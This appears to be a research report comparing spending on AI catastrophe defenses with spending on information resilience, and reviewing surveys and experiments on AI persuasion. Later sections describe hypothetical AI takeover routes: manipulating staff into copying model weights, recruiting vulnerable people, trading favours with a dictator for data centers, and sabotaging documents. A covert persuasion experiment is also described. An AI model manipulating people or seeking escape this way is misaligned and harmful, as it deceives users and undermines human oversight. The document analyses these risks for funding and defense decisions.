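Meta has been the largest private funder of fact-checkers. It began its third-party fact-checking program in December 2016, after criticism of false stories on Facebook during the US presidential election, and paid independent organizations to examine posts. If they rated a post false, Meta labeled it with a warning and showed it to fewer people, but didn't normally delete it. The program excluded posts by politicians. It grew to include more than 90 organizations working in over 60 languages.

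Meta said in 2022 that it had spent more than $100 million on fact-checking since 2016, about $17 million a year. That is slightly less than the company earned in an average hour of 2024, but it was a lot of money for the recipients. Full Fact, a British charity, earned $171,800 from the program in the first half of 2019, and payments depended on how many posts an organization checked. Meta's spending falls under information resilience in the broad count, since the program began well before people worried about AI-written propaganda.

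Meta reported that when it placed warnings over false posts about COVID-19, people did not go on to view the post 95% of the time. This shows that the warnings reduced exposure to false claims, but the figure doesn't measure whether people believed the correction. Meta also had little reason to publish less favorable results, since it makes money by selling users' attention to advertisers.

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that the program would end in the United States, arguing that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. The fact-checkers replied that they had never removed anyone's post, and that Meta alone decided what happened to a post after they rated it. Both points can be true, because a fact-checker may rate each post fairly but choose more posts from one side, and readers who see a warning on a favorite politician's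 claim won't much care which organization imposed the penalty. Independent studies of how fact-checkers chose their subjects could have tested the accusation, but Meta made its decision without waiting for any.

Meta stopped paying about ten American fact-checking partners in the spring of 2025. It kept the fact-checking program in other countries at that time, so fact-checkers there still depended on a company whose chief executive had just criticized the approach.

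### Community Notes

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system it adapted from X. Volunteers write short corrections, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to take over the system, and readers may trust a note more when it doesn't come from an expert organization.

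Meta's requirement that volunteers agree on a note keeps most notes from being published. By September 2025, volunteers had written about 15,000 notes, and Meta had published roughly 900 (6%). Volunteers often can't agree on notes about the most divisive claims, or they agree only after most people have seen the post. Meta doesn't penalize posts that receive notes, so it keeps showing them as widely as before.

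Volunteers rely on professional fact-checkers more than Meta's change suggests. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found in 2025 that at least one in 20 English-language notes on X linked to a fact-checking organization's work, and that the share was higher among notes that users rated helpful. When disproving a claim requires inspecting documents or calling a witness, a volunteer will usually look for someone who has already done it. Meta no longer pays for fact-checking in the United States, but its volunteers can still use the results.

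AI could make the notes faster and cheaper to produce, since a model can draft a correction within seconds of a post going up. It could also help an attacker control many volunteer accounts that pretend to disagree with each other. The system is vulnerable to this because it relies on agreement between opponents.

### Fact-checkers' finances

Fact-checkers had worried for years about depending on Meta. The International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the field and surveys its members, found that Meta's program supplied a little under half of the average organization's income in 2024. Grants were the other main source. Some small organizations earned most of their income from Meta, while the fact-checking desks at big news agencies could survive without it.

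Funding from other technology companies has not filled the gap. Google and YouTube gave the network $13.2 million in 2022 for a global fund that would award grants in several rounds. But in October 2025 Full Fact announced that Google had ended its support, which had been worth more than £1 million the year before. Selling subscriptions is difficult because the people most likely to pay for a fact-check are rarely the ones who believed the false claim. Some organizations now sell training courses or newsroom software, and a few sell their work to AI companies that want more accurate answers. An AI company could become as important a source of income as Meta was, and that income could end just as suddenly.

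## The totals compared, and the reasons for the division

Governments, companies and foundations together spend far more on defenses against pathogens and cyberattacks than on defenses against manipulation. The ratio ranges from about 4:1 to more than 100:1, depending mostly on how much journalism and culture counts as information resilience. Money given because of AI risk is harder to compare, and in 2025 more of it may have gone to information resilience than to pathogen and cyber defenses.

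### The combined table

All sums are in millions of dollars, with pounds converted at $1.33 and euros at an assumed $1.15. Most rows give one year's spending, for 2025 or the nearest year with a figure. The last four rows are promises and credits, which can't be added to the rest. The chokepoint column includes masks, vaccines and other diffuse protection against the same threats. A dash means there is no identifiable sum.

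| Funder | Chokepoint defenses | Information resilience | General AI safety | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 65 | 16 | 351 | – |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | – | 4–14 | – | – |
| Longview, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | 2–3 | 2 | 37–40 | 90 |
| Humanity AI and MacArthur, 2025–26 | – | 2–6 | – | – |
| US government, 2025 (CAISI 2026) | 6,699 | 80–92 | 10 | FBI and intelligence units |
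| British government, year to March 2026 | no total | unpublished | 88 | – |
| European Union, yearly average | 1,420 | 18 | – | – |
| Companies, cash | 14–17 | 17 | unpublished | 5 |
| US public broadcasting, 2025 | – | 535 | – | – |
| BBC World Service | – | 530 | – | – |
| EU culture, media and citizens' programs | – | 690 | – | – |
| *Promise:* OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | – | – | – | over 130 |
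| *Promise:* British security package, several years | 393 | – | 160 | – |
| *Credits:* OpenAI and Anthropic, list value | 1,400 | – | – | – |
| *Credits:* NVIDIA, five years | – | – | 250 | – |

The company cash row is the weakest because it combines cyber donations from 2026 with Meta's average payments to fact-checkers up to 2022, and leaves out what companies spend on their own investigators and alignment researchers. The $5 million in the unknown column is the last round of the developers' AI Safety Fund. Manifund reports that this fund now seems to be winding down.

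Smaller funds that Manifund lists, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund at about $15 million, would add roughly $30 million for 2025, but their spending isn't split by threat either. The table omits the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge and Humanity AI's $500 million because very little of either sum has a recipient.

### Three ways to count

| What counts | Chokepoint to information |
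|---|---|
| Narrow count, 2025 | anywhere from below 1 to 1 up to 27 to 1 |
| Narrow count, commitments made in 2026 | at least 13 to 1 |
| Broad count of security and counter-influence programs, 2025 | 50 or 60 to 1 |
| Broadest count, with US public broadcasting | 12 to 1 |
| Broadest count, with the World Service and EU programs as well | 4 to 1 |

In the narrow count for 2025, the chokepoint side has at most $68 million, nearly all of it from Coefficient's biosecurity grants. The information side has $18 million to $20 million, including Coefficient's forecasting grants, SFF's information grants and MacArthur's first AI grants, which Granted AI's *AI Ethics Grants* dates to the fall of 2025. The ratio of chokepoint to information funding is therefore at most 3.7 to 1. It would fall below 1 to 1 if less than about 27% of the biosecurity money was given because of AI.

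That seems unlikely, because the announcement *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* describes more than one way AI could endanger biosecurity, starting with helping people who want new biological weapons. But the motive for the forecasting grants is just as uncertain, and without them the ratio could be as high as 27 to 1.

The 2026 figures are clearer. For chokepoint defenses, Britain's security package and the companies' cyber donations come to at least $407 million, before counting anything from Coefficient. A generous estimate for information resilience is about $31 million. It assumes that Coefficient spent everything it had planned to spend on reasoning tools, that the new $10 million for AI journalism leaves newsrooms free to choose their stories, and that SFF gave information the same 6% share as in 2025. The ratio is 13 to 1, or 18 to 1 if all of Coefficient's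 2026 biosecurity money is included. Even if the OpenAI Foundation had given its entire $130 million to information resilience, chokepoint defenses would still have about 2.5 times as much.

Most of that lead comes from the British government. Without its funding, the chokepoint side has between $14 million and $167 million, depending on how much of Coefficient's biosecurity giving counts. Information resilience would then lead only if AI had prompted less than about a tenth of that giving. Including credits widens the chokepoint lead. At list value, they raise the 13 to 1 ratio to 58 to 1. If they cost the companies only 15% of that value, as Anthropic's reported margin implies, the ratio is 20 to 1.

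In the broad count, physical and technical defenses total $8.2 billion, and information resilience totals $138 million to $165 million. No plausible error in the smaller sum could close the gap, but the size of the gap is less certain. Replacing CISA's budget with the $12.2 billion for cybersecurity across American civilian departments would roughly double the ratio. Removing the US counter-influence and misinformation funding that the government has since withdrawn would also roughly double it, to between 110 and 140 to 1.

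Counting public-service media as information funding would reduce the ratio more than any other change. The programs in the table leave the information side $6.3 billion short of parity. The license fee for the BBC's domestic services would cover much of that gap, and funding for other European broadcasters could cover the rest. But a fair comparison would then have to include those countries' security and health budgets, so it is unclear whether the information side would become the larger one.

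A stricter definition of a chokepoint changes the result just as much. Export enforcement at BIS costs at most $122 million a year, identifiable grants for DNA screening come to about $3 million, and companies have given $14 million to $17 million in cash to repair shared open-source software. These add up to about $140 million, roughly the same as the total for information resilience. This is a minimum, because CISA also does some work on shared software and DNA suppliers pay for their own screening. Still, most of the 50 or 60 to 1 gap is money for vaccines, medical stockpiles and the protection of individual networks, which are not chokepoint defenses under the stricter definition.

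### Where the funders agree and differ

Funders worried about AI catastrophe put most of their money into general AI safety, which received 81% of Coefficient's 2025 funding shown in the table. These funders spend little on either biosecurity or information work, so funding one takes little money from the other.

Unlike private funders, governments spend most of their money on long-standing programs for cybersecurity and health emergencies, which grew over decades in response to ordinary hacking and disease. Companies mainly fund defenses against cyberattacks, mostly by giving credits. Public-interest foundations are the exception. They support journalism and public discussion, and have no identifiable spending on pathogens or software flaws.

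Nearly all of them spend little on work against manipulation by AI systems themselves. The largest identifiable cash grants for this work are two from Founders Pledge, which total $0.7 million.

### Earlier breakdowns of the field

Few people have sorted this spending by threat. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), described earlier, comes closest, but it has no category for information. It also reports that SFF used to give more to work on nuclear war and on resilience to any kind of disaster, before AI came to dominate its budget. The analyst doubts that corrections would change any category's share by more than a few percentage points.

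*A genealogy of AI safety* covers much more of the field. It records $763.6 million in itemized grants from 2005 to June 2026 and sorts them by research direction. Field-building received the most, $326 million, and evaluations came second with almost $97 million. The evaluations total includes the AI Safety Fund's grants for biological, cyber and agent testing, so it combines money for different threats.

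The category totals also depend heavily on how grants are labeled. Interpretability gets only about $1 million, while all $10 million from Schmidt Sciences is counted under evaluations. But both the history and the table show that general work dominates and that government money has become very large, overtaking philanthropy around 2023. The history also shows why pledges should be counted separately from payments. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency company that later collapsed, promised about $160 million and paid out $18.7 million in named AI safety grants.

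Manifund's list of 13 funders adds up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted more than once, but the list has no column for threats. Manifund's grants database, Trace, had recorded $3.5 billion by November 2026. Trace tags grants by cause, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the tags and that some of the fund totals are guesses.

Two older efforts each concern a single threat. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* put all philanthropy for nuclear security at perhaps $30 million, about the same as the generous estimate for AI-motivated information work in 2026. A reader of *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* suspected an error in its spreadsheet, which seemed to count Wellcome, a large health funder, in full under each of its five focus areas instead of dividing it among them. Any table that lists a funder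 under several causes can inflate its totals this way.

The Paris Peace Forum (2026) comes closest to asking how the money divides. It estimates that philanthropy gives about one dollar to AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in making AI more capable, and that almost none of this philanthropic money goes to cybersecurity. It blames the way funders allocate money more than a shortage of money. The table is consistent with this, since nearly all the identifiable cyber money comes from governments and companies. Philanthropists concerned about AI have therefore neglected one of the chokepoint defenses too.

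### Reasons that funders have given

Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main limit, and on its *Project Tailwind* page it calls top talent the bottleneck. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams, so giving $1 billion in a year works out to about $23 million per person. Most of Coefficient's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

The post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by a Coefficient employee, adds that many important gaps have attracted no good applications. Filling these gaps means planning new organizations and recruiting people to run them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing proposals. Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals to free up time for this work.

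Small projects do not seem to lack applicants, though. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round for AI safety grants of $5,000 to $50,000, arguing that the field had too few grantmakers to handle small opportunities. According to Manifund, the round drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money. There may therefore be good small proposals that nobody at a large funder has time to read, in AI safety generally if not in persuasion.

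But a staff shortage doesn't explain why Coefficient's biosecurity giving more than doubled at the same time. Coefficient could also recruit founders for organizations that work on manipulation, as it does for other gaps.

Coefficient's chief executive also considers democracy, a related field, less neglected than other causes, and the broadest count supports this for journalism.

Zaremba's focus on large, near-term risks could justify the OpenAI Foundation's work on biology and cybersecurity. It is a weaker reason to leave out influence campaigns, because state-linked groups already run them largely through autonomous AI.

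The Trump administration has been the most explicit about its reasons, defending its closures and grant cancellations as a way to protect free speech. That explains most of the American cuts, but the budgets were already small before the administration took office.

OpenAI justifies its cyber program by arguing that AI-enabled attacks will become much more common within months and that defenders have little time to prepare. It had already offered states and water utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help after attacks on American water systems.

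### Reasons that can only be inferred

Commercial interest probably also influenced the companies. OpenAI announced its $1 billion program together with more than 35 products and services from partners that use its cyber models. A utility that learns to use Daybreak for free may pay for it later. OpenAI has no comparable product to sell against manipulation.

OpenAI also had reason to repair its reputation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) connects the pledge with the criticism that followed the Hugging Face breach in July. Neither motive rules out sincere concern about attacks or explains why governments spend so much on the same defenses.

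Chokepoint defenses probably also attract funding because their results are easy to see. Anthropic can publish the number of flaws it has found, and BIS can report its fines. But this doesn't explain philanthropic funding well, since Coefficient spends most of its AI money on general safety work, including alignment research, whose success is at least as hard to observe as that of a media literacy course.

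There is some evidence that private funders worry about political exposure. Manifund reports that SFF's organizers do not want to support work that would "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse", and that in 2026 they asked a panel of outside organizations for advice on 30 to 35 disputed grants. But these concerns were about what grantees say on AI, and there is no sign that SFF turned down a fact-checker or a manipulation study because of them. The American closures may have frightened other donors away, but none of the large AI safety funders has said so. Ford has reorganized its giving around democracy despite the risk.

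The last possible reason is a belief that people can correct the harm from persuasion after it starts, while nobody can recall a released pathogen. OpenAI's criteria for tracking dangerous abilities come closest to stating this belief, though the company never said that this was why it stopped tracking persuasion. Coefficient's plans for mirror bacteria suggest that it also prioritizes irreversible harms. Google, which tracks harmful manipulation, seems less confident that persuasion differs from other risks in this way.

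## Estimates of how much AI risk comes through persuasion

If persuasion accounted for very little of the catastrophic risk from AI, it would make sense to spend very little on defenses against it, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of its share. Researchers have asked experts which catastrophes they expect and which dangers worry them most, but not how much of the risk depends on an AI convincing, manipulating or recruiting people. Forecasters have estimated the danger from AI-assisted pathogens, and experimenters have measured how well chatbots change opinions, but none of these results can substitute for an estimate of persuasion's share of the risk.

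### The 2021 survey of AI catastrophes

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the survey that comes closest to dividing the risk by route, but its responses date from August 2020. It went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, including staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause.

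The descriptions of the five don't mention persuasion, but it could play a part in all of them, as the last column of this table suggests.

| Scenario | What happens | A possible role for persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | It talks people into giving it access or resources |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and humans lose control | They gain influence by winning people's trust |
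| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about | They learn to please users by misleading them |
| War | AI makes a war between humans far worse | Propaganda helps to start the war |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe | A violent group uses AI to recruit members |

The median estimate for each of the five specific scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, while "other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Persuasion's share of the risk could be higher than 20%, because persuasion could also account for much of the risk in the five specific scenarios. It could also be lower, because respondents may have had quite different dangers in mind when they estimated "other scenarios". Some described these scenarios in comments, but most of the scenarios they described had never appeared in a public write-up.

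The respondents also disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of the researchers who ran it acknowledged that the scenarios were not fully separate and called the results "signposts". The respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so they had no experience of chatbots that hundreds of millions of people consult.

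### What people worry about most

Newer surveys do cover persuasion, but they measure concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion came second at 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, tied for third at 73% with authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

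These percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't show how likely each scenario is. Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent might be concerned about a scenario because it seems especially likely, especially disastrous, or both. Suppose one harm has a 90% chance of doing one unit of damage, and another has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units. The expected damage is 0.9 units from the first and 10 from the second, yet someone could reasonably feel extreme concern about both. False information resembles the first harm, since it is already common and most cases do limited damage, while engineered viruses resemble the second.

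The researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but did not divide it by route. Their answers suggest that a division would have been unreliable. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI advances of any kind would cause such an outcome. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that it would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, although this is only one way for the first outcome to happen and so can't be more likely. A question about extinction through persuasion might also produce a high number by bringing a vivid possibility to mind. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked.

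*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more recent and gets closer to estimating the share of AI risk that comes through persuasion. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts normally answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The 272 experts chose the three of 24 AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030.

| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
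|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralization of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If every expert used all three choices, the two information risks together received just under 15% of the choices, compared with 9% for weapons and cyberattacks. The 15% doesn't measure persuasion's share of the danger, because a choice counts the same whether the expert considered the risk overwhelming or barely put it third, and the question was about harm in general rather than catastrophe. People could also lose a shared sense of reality without anyone trying to persuade them, for example if each person sees different AI-generated content.

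The ranking also depends on how the researchers defined the categories. They grouped weapons and cyberattacks together but split information harms into two categories. Between 22% and 44% of the experts chose at least one of those two, depending on how many chose both, so a single information category might have ranked first.

The best-known ranking, in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), covers all global risks, not just those from AI. The more than 1,300 people surveyed ranked misinformation and disinformation second in severity among 33 risks over the next two years and fourth over ten. Cyber insecurity ranked sixth over two years. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", a separate item, ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten.

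The report suggests that respondents may consider AI a distant danger or think of it as part of other risks, including misinformation. The misinformation ranking also covers lies that people spread without AI. In ranking risks over a two-year horizon, respondents didn't share the priorities of governments that spend 50 or 60 times as much on chokepoint defenses as on information resilience. But the ranking doesn't include probabilities or show how much worse the second risk is than the sixth.

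The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence published in February 2026, has a section on influence and manipulation but gives no probability for this route. It finds many documented cases of people using AI to influence others, but little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or unusually effective. For example, only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. The review predates the September reports that state-linked groups were running campaigns largely through autonomous AI, though those reports don't establish that the campaigns changed many minds.

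### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Researchers have estimated biological risk numerically, but no comparable estimate exists for persuasion. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how specific AI capabilities and safeguards would change that risk.

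In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% if AI models lacked several abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and at 1.5% if they gained them. With mandatory DNA screening and safeguards on the AI models, the median expert expected the risk to fall back to about 0.4%. Together, the two measures would therefore remove about 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that those abilities added, but the estimate doesn't show how much screening would achieve alone.

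A second estimate uses a different method and reaches a similar result. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines past cases, expert judgments and the frequency of comparable events in a simple model of attacks by lone individuals. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

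These forecasts are still informed guesses. No one has observed enough deliberate epidemics to check whether 0.3% is right, and the experts' answers may depend on how the questions were worded as much as the AI researchers' answers did. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people, though terrible, would also be smaller than the catastrophes that most concern AI safety funders. But the forecasts let a funder compare the risk with and without screening, and nobody can do that for media literacy or reasoning tools.

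A similar study of persuasion would first need an event that forecasters could recognize. Epidemics have a death toll, and investigators can often trace their origin, but "an AI gains power by manipulating people" could describe anything from a popular chatbot with political opinions to a coup. A narrower event might work better, such as an employee at an AI company copying a model's weights because the model asked for them. Forecasters could estimate the probability of that event and how much it would fall if the company tested its models for manipulation before release.

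### AI against champion debaters

Experiments can at least show how good AI is at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared AI models with people who argue for a living or have won prizes for it. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without knowing which, then rated their agreement again.

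The AI models shifted ratings by about 14 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. Each human group did worse.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after further coaching. They had practiced against the AI and seen what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost by about four points.

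The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote more. It sent almost 300 words per reply within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were bad at noticing false ones, so an AI that invented its evidence might be about as convincing as one that didn't.

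In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new gifts.

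This evidence goes further than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found AI about as persuasive as ordinary people in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also points to strong effects. It tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. However, all of these people had agreed to take part in a study, so nobody had to find them or compete for their attention. Hackenburg's human persuaders were also strangers working by text, and a friend or a canvasser at the front door might have done better.

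### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The largest test of AI persuasion in conditions resembling daily life, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), gave a very different result. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

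To illustrate the results, the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. One open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A more sensitive scale combining three questions did detect an effect from the covert argument, but it was a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

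The main obstacle to persuasion was that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it relates to jobs, money and AI, so they expected it to come up often. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group never encountered the subject. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, usually in a few sentences.

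Even the people who saw the arguments changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation, and users with more opportunities for persuasion were no more persuaded. Some people in the covert group also noticed the persuasion. On average, the group found the chatbot slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it, which would be a disadvantage for any company that tried this.

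The contrast between 1 and 21 points probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Most of the 21 points might have disappeared within months, given how quickly the effects faded in Hackenburg's study. The researchers also kept the instructions deliberately mild and didn't train the model to be more persuasive. A determined company could use stronger instructions and do that training, at a greater risk of discovery.

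The experiment is good evidence against the popular fear that a company could swing a country's opinions by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. Persuasion can still do harm, since 1 point can decide a close election. Coefficient Giving paid for the study, so it also spent money on persuasion outside its forecasting and reasoning program. The paper doesn't give the size of the grant.

### Recruits and officials

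An election depends on millions of people, but an AI trying to escape human control might need to persuade only a few. Both experiments mostly measured average changes in opinion, which can hide a few people who are persuaded far more than the rest. Suppose a chatbot could persuade three people in every 10,000 to help it break the law. The covert group had about 1,150 members by the end, so it probably would not have included any such person. Even if it had included one, the average would hardly have changed.

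On the other hand, Hackenburg's participants were only changing answers on a survey and risked at most £1, while an engineer who copies a model's weights for an AI risks prison. Being good at changing opinions may not help an AI much in persuading someone to take that risk. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior could be unrelated, and in which conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to take political action.

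An AI trying to recruit people could also use methods that neither experiment tested. It could choose lonely or resentful people, talk to them every day for a year, pay them or threaten to reveal their secrets. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI would build trust before manipulating anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways tend to find it more persuasive, and that some users of companion apps have become strongly dependent on them. The covert experiment lasted eight weeks, but it consisted of brief remarks about economics, so it was a poor test of persuasion within a friendship.

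Government officials are harder targets in some ways. They have advisers, rivals and procedures, so an AI would have to persuade several people unless nobody checked what it said. But it might have more opportunities than the covert chatbot, which had few because basic income rarely comes up in everyday conversations, such as requests for a recipe. A minister who uses an AI system to prepare for every meeting gives it an opportunity each time, on the subjects where the minister has power.

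In that position, an AI might not need to argue, because it could leave out or distort important facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one small experiment that resembles this. In it, 108 people did realistic tasks involving documents of 40,000 words, and the AI's sabotage raised their error rate by 40 percentage points within half an hour. The participants had $30 at stake and no colleagues to consult, so a real ministry might catch more of the errors, though it might also have more documents to read.

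Fraud provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Criminals have used AI-generated voices and video to impersonate people, and company executives have authorized transfers of millions as a result. These cases show that AI can help deceive people with authority and a lot to lose. The success rate is unknown, because nobody has reliable statistics on failed attempts and many victims are too embarrassed to report successful ones.

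### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

Even with perfect knowledge of how catastrophes happen, we could not assign persuasion a single share of the risk, because many catastrophes would require both persuaded people and a physical or technical step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a hostile AI would at first need people to keep supplying it with electricity and hardware. It might, for example, offer a dictator technological or political advantages in exchange for actions that served its goals. If those actions included giving it data centers, it would have gained a technical source of power through persuasion.

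Cyberattacks can begin the same way. A criminal with a cloned voice may trick a system administrator into revealing a password and use it to break into the network. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats persuasion as both a danger in itself and a means to other severe attacks, since an AI could hold targeted conversations with many people at once without getting tired. The epidemic forecasts may also include some deaths that result from persuasion. If a violent movement used a chatbot to recruit a biologist who then made a virus, the deaths would count toward the forecasters' total.

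In a hypothetical set of 100 possible AI catastrophes, 50 need both persuasion and a physical or technical step, 10 need only persuasion, 30 need only a physical or technical step, and 10 need neither. Three different figures for persuasion's share would then be correct.

| How to count | Persuasion | Physical and technical routes | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every catastrophe that needs the route | 60% | 80% | 10% | 150% |
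| Catastrophes that need both, split equally | 35% | 55% | 10% | 100% |
| Only catastrophes that need no other route | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |

The first count is the most useful for judging a defense, because stopping either step would prevent the catastrophe. DNA screening could stop the recruited biologist, and so could anything that made the recruitment fail. This count's total exceeds 100% because the same lives saved could be credited to both defenses. The second count adds up to 100%, but its equal split is arbitrary. The third gives persuasion its smallest share and leaves out 50 of the 60 catastrophes that could not happen without persuasion.

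In real cases, the contribution of persuasion would be harder to isolate. An AI might persuade someone when it could just as easily have paid them or hacked their computer, so preventing the persuasion would achieve little. Manipulation might also weaken trust in government for years without causing a disaster, then lead people to ignore health authorities during a pandemic. Persuasion would have made the pandemic worse, but nobody could trace the harm to a particular conversation.

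The same problem came up when a reader tried to use the 2021 survey's probabilities to compare the value of different kinds of safety research. Clarke objected that the respondents were very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that one kind of work could make several scenarios less likely. Clarke recommended comparing specific plans instead. The reader replied that broad comparisons take much less work, and that very uncertain estimates are still worth using when nobody has better ones.

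That reply is somewhat convincing for the survey's five scenarios, which 75 people estimated, but much less so for persuasion, which nobody has estimated. The available evidence is compatible with a share of a few percent if the share counts only catastrophes that need persuasion and nothing else, and with well over half if it counts every catastrophe in which an AI has to win someone's cooperation. No survey, forecast or experiment supports a narrower range, so there is no defensible estimate of persuasion's share. Anyone who uses a number is making an assumption and has to specify which of these shares it describes.

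## Whether persuasion defenses are underfunded

The simplest argument that persuasion defenses are underfunded has three premises: persuasion carries a sizable share of the catastrophic risk from AI, defenses against it receive a far smaller share of the funding, and funding should be proportional to risk. On this view, if persuasion carries a fifth of the risk, funders should move money toward information resilience until it gets about a fifth of the spending.

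The first premise may be true, but the evidence fits any share from a few percent to well over half. The second is true under most ways of counting. Spending on defenses against pathogens and cyberattacks is 50 or 60 times spending on counter-influence and similar work, although the two are about equal if only strict chokepoints count. The third premise is wrong as stated, and better figures for risk and spending would not change that.

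### The next dollar

Whether a defense is underfunded depends on its marginal return, which is the risk reduction that the next dollar buys. If half of all the danger came from a threat that no defense could reduce, giving that threat half the money would achieve nothing. A small danger could deserve a large budget if each grant removed a good part of it.

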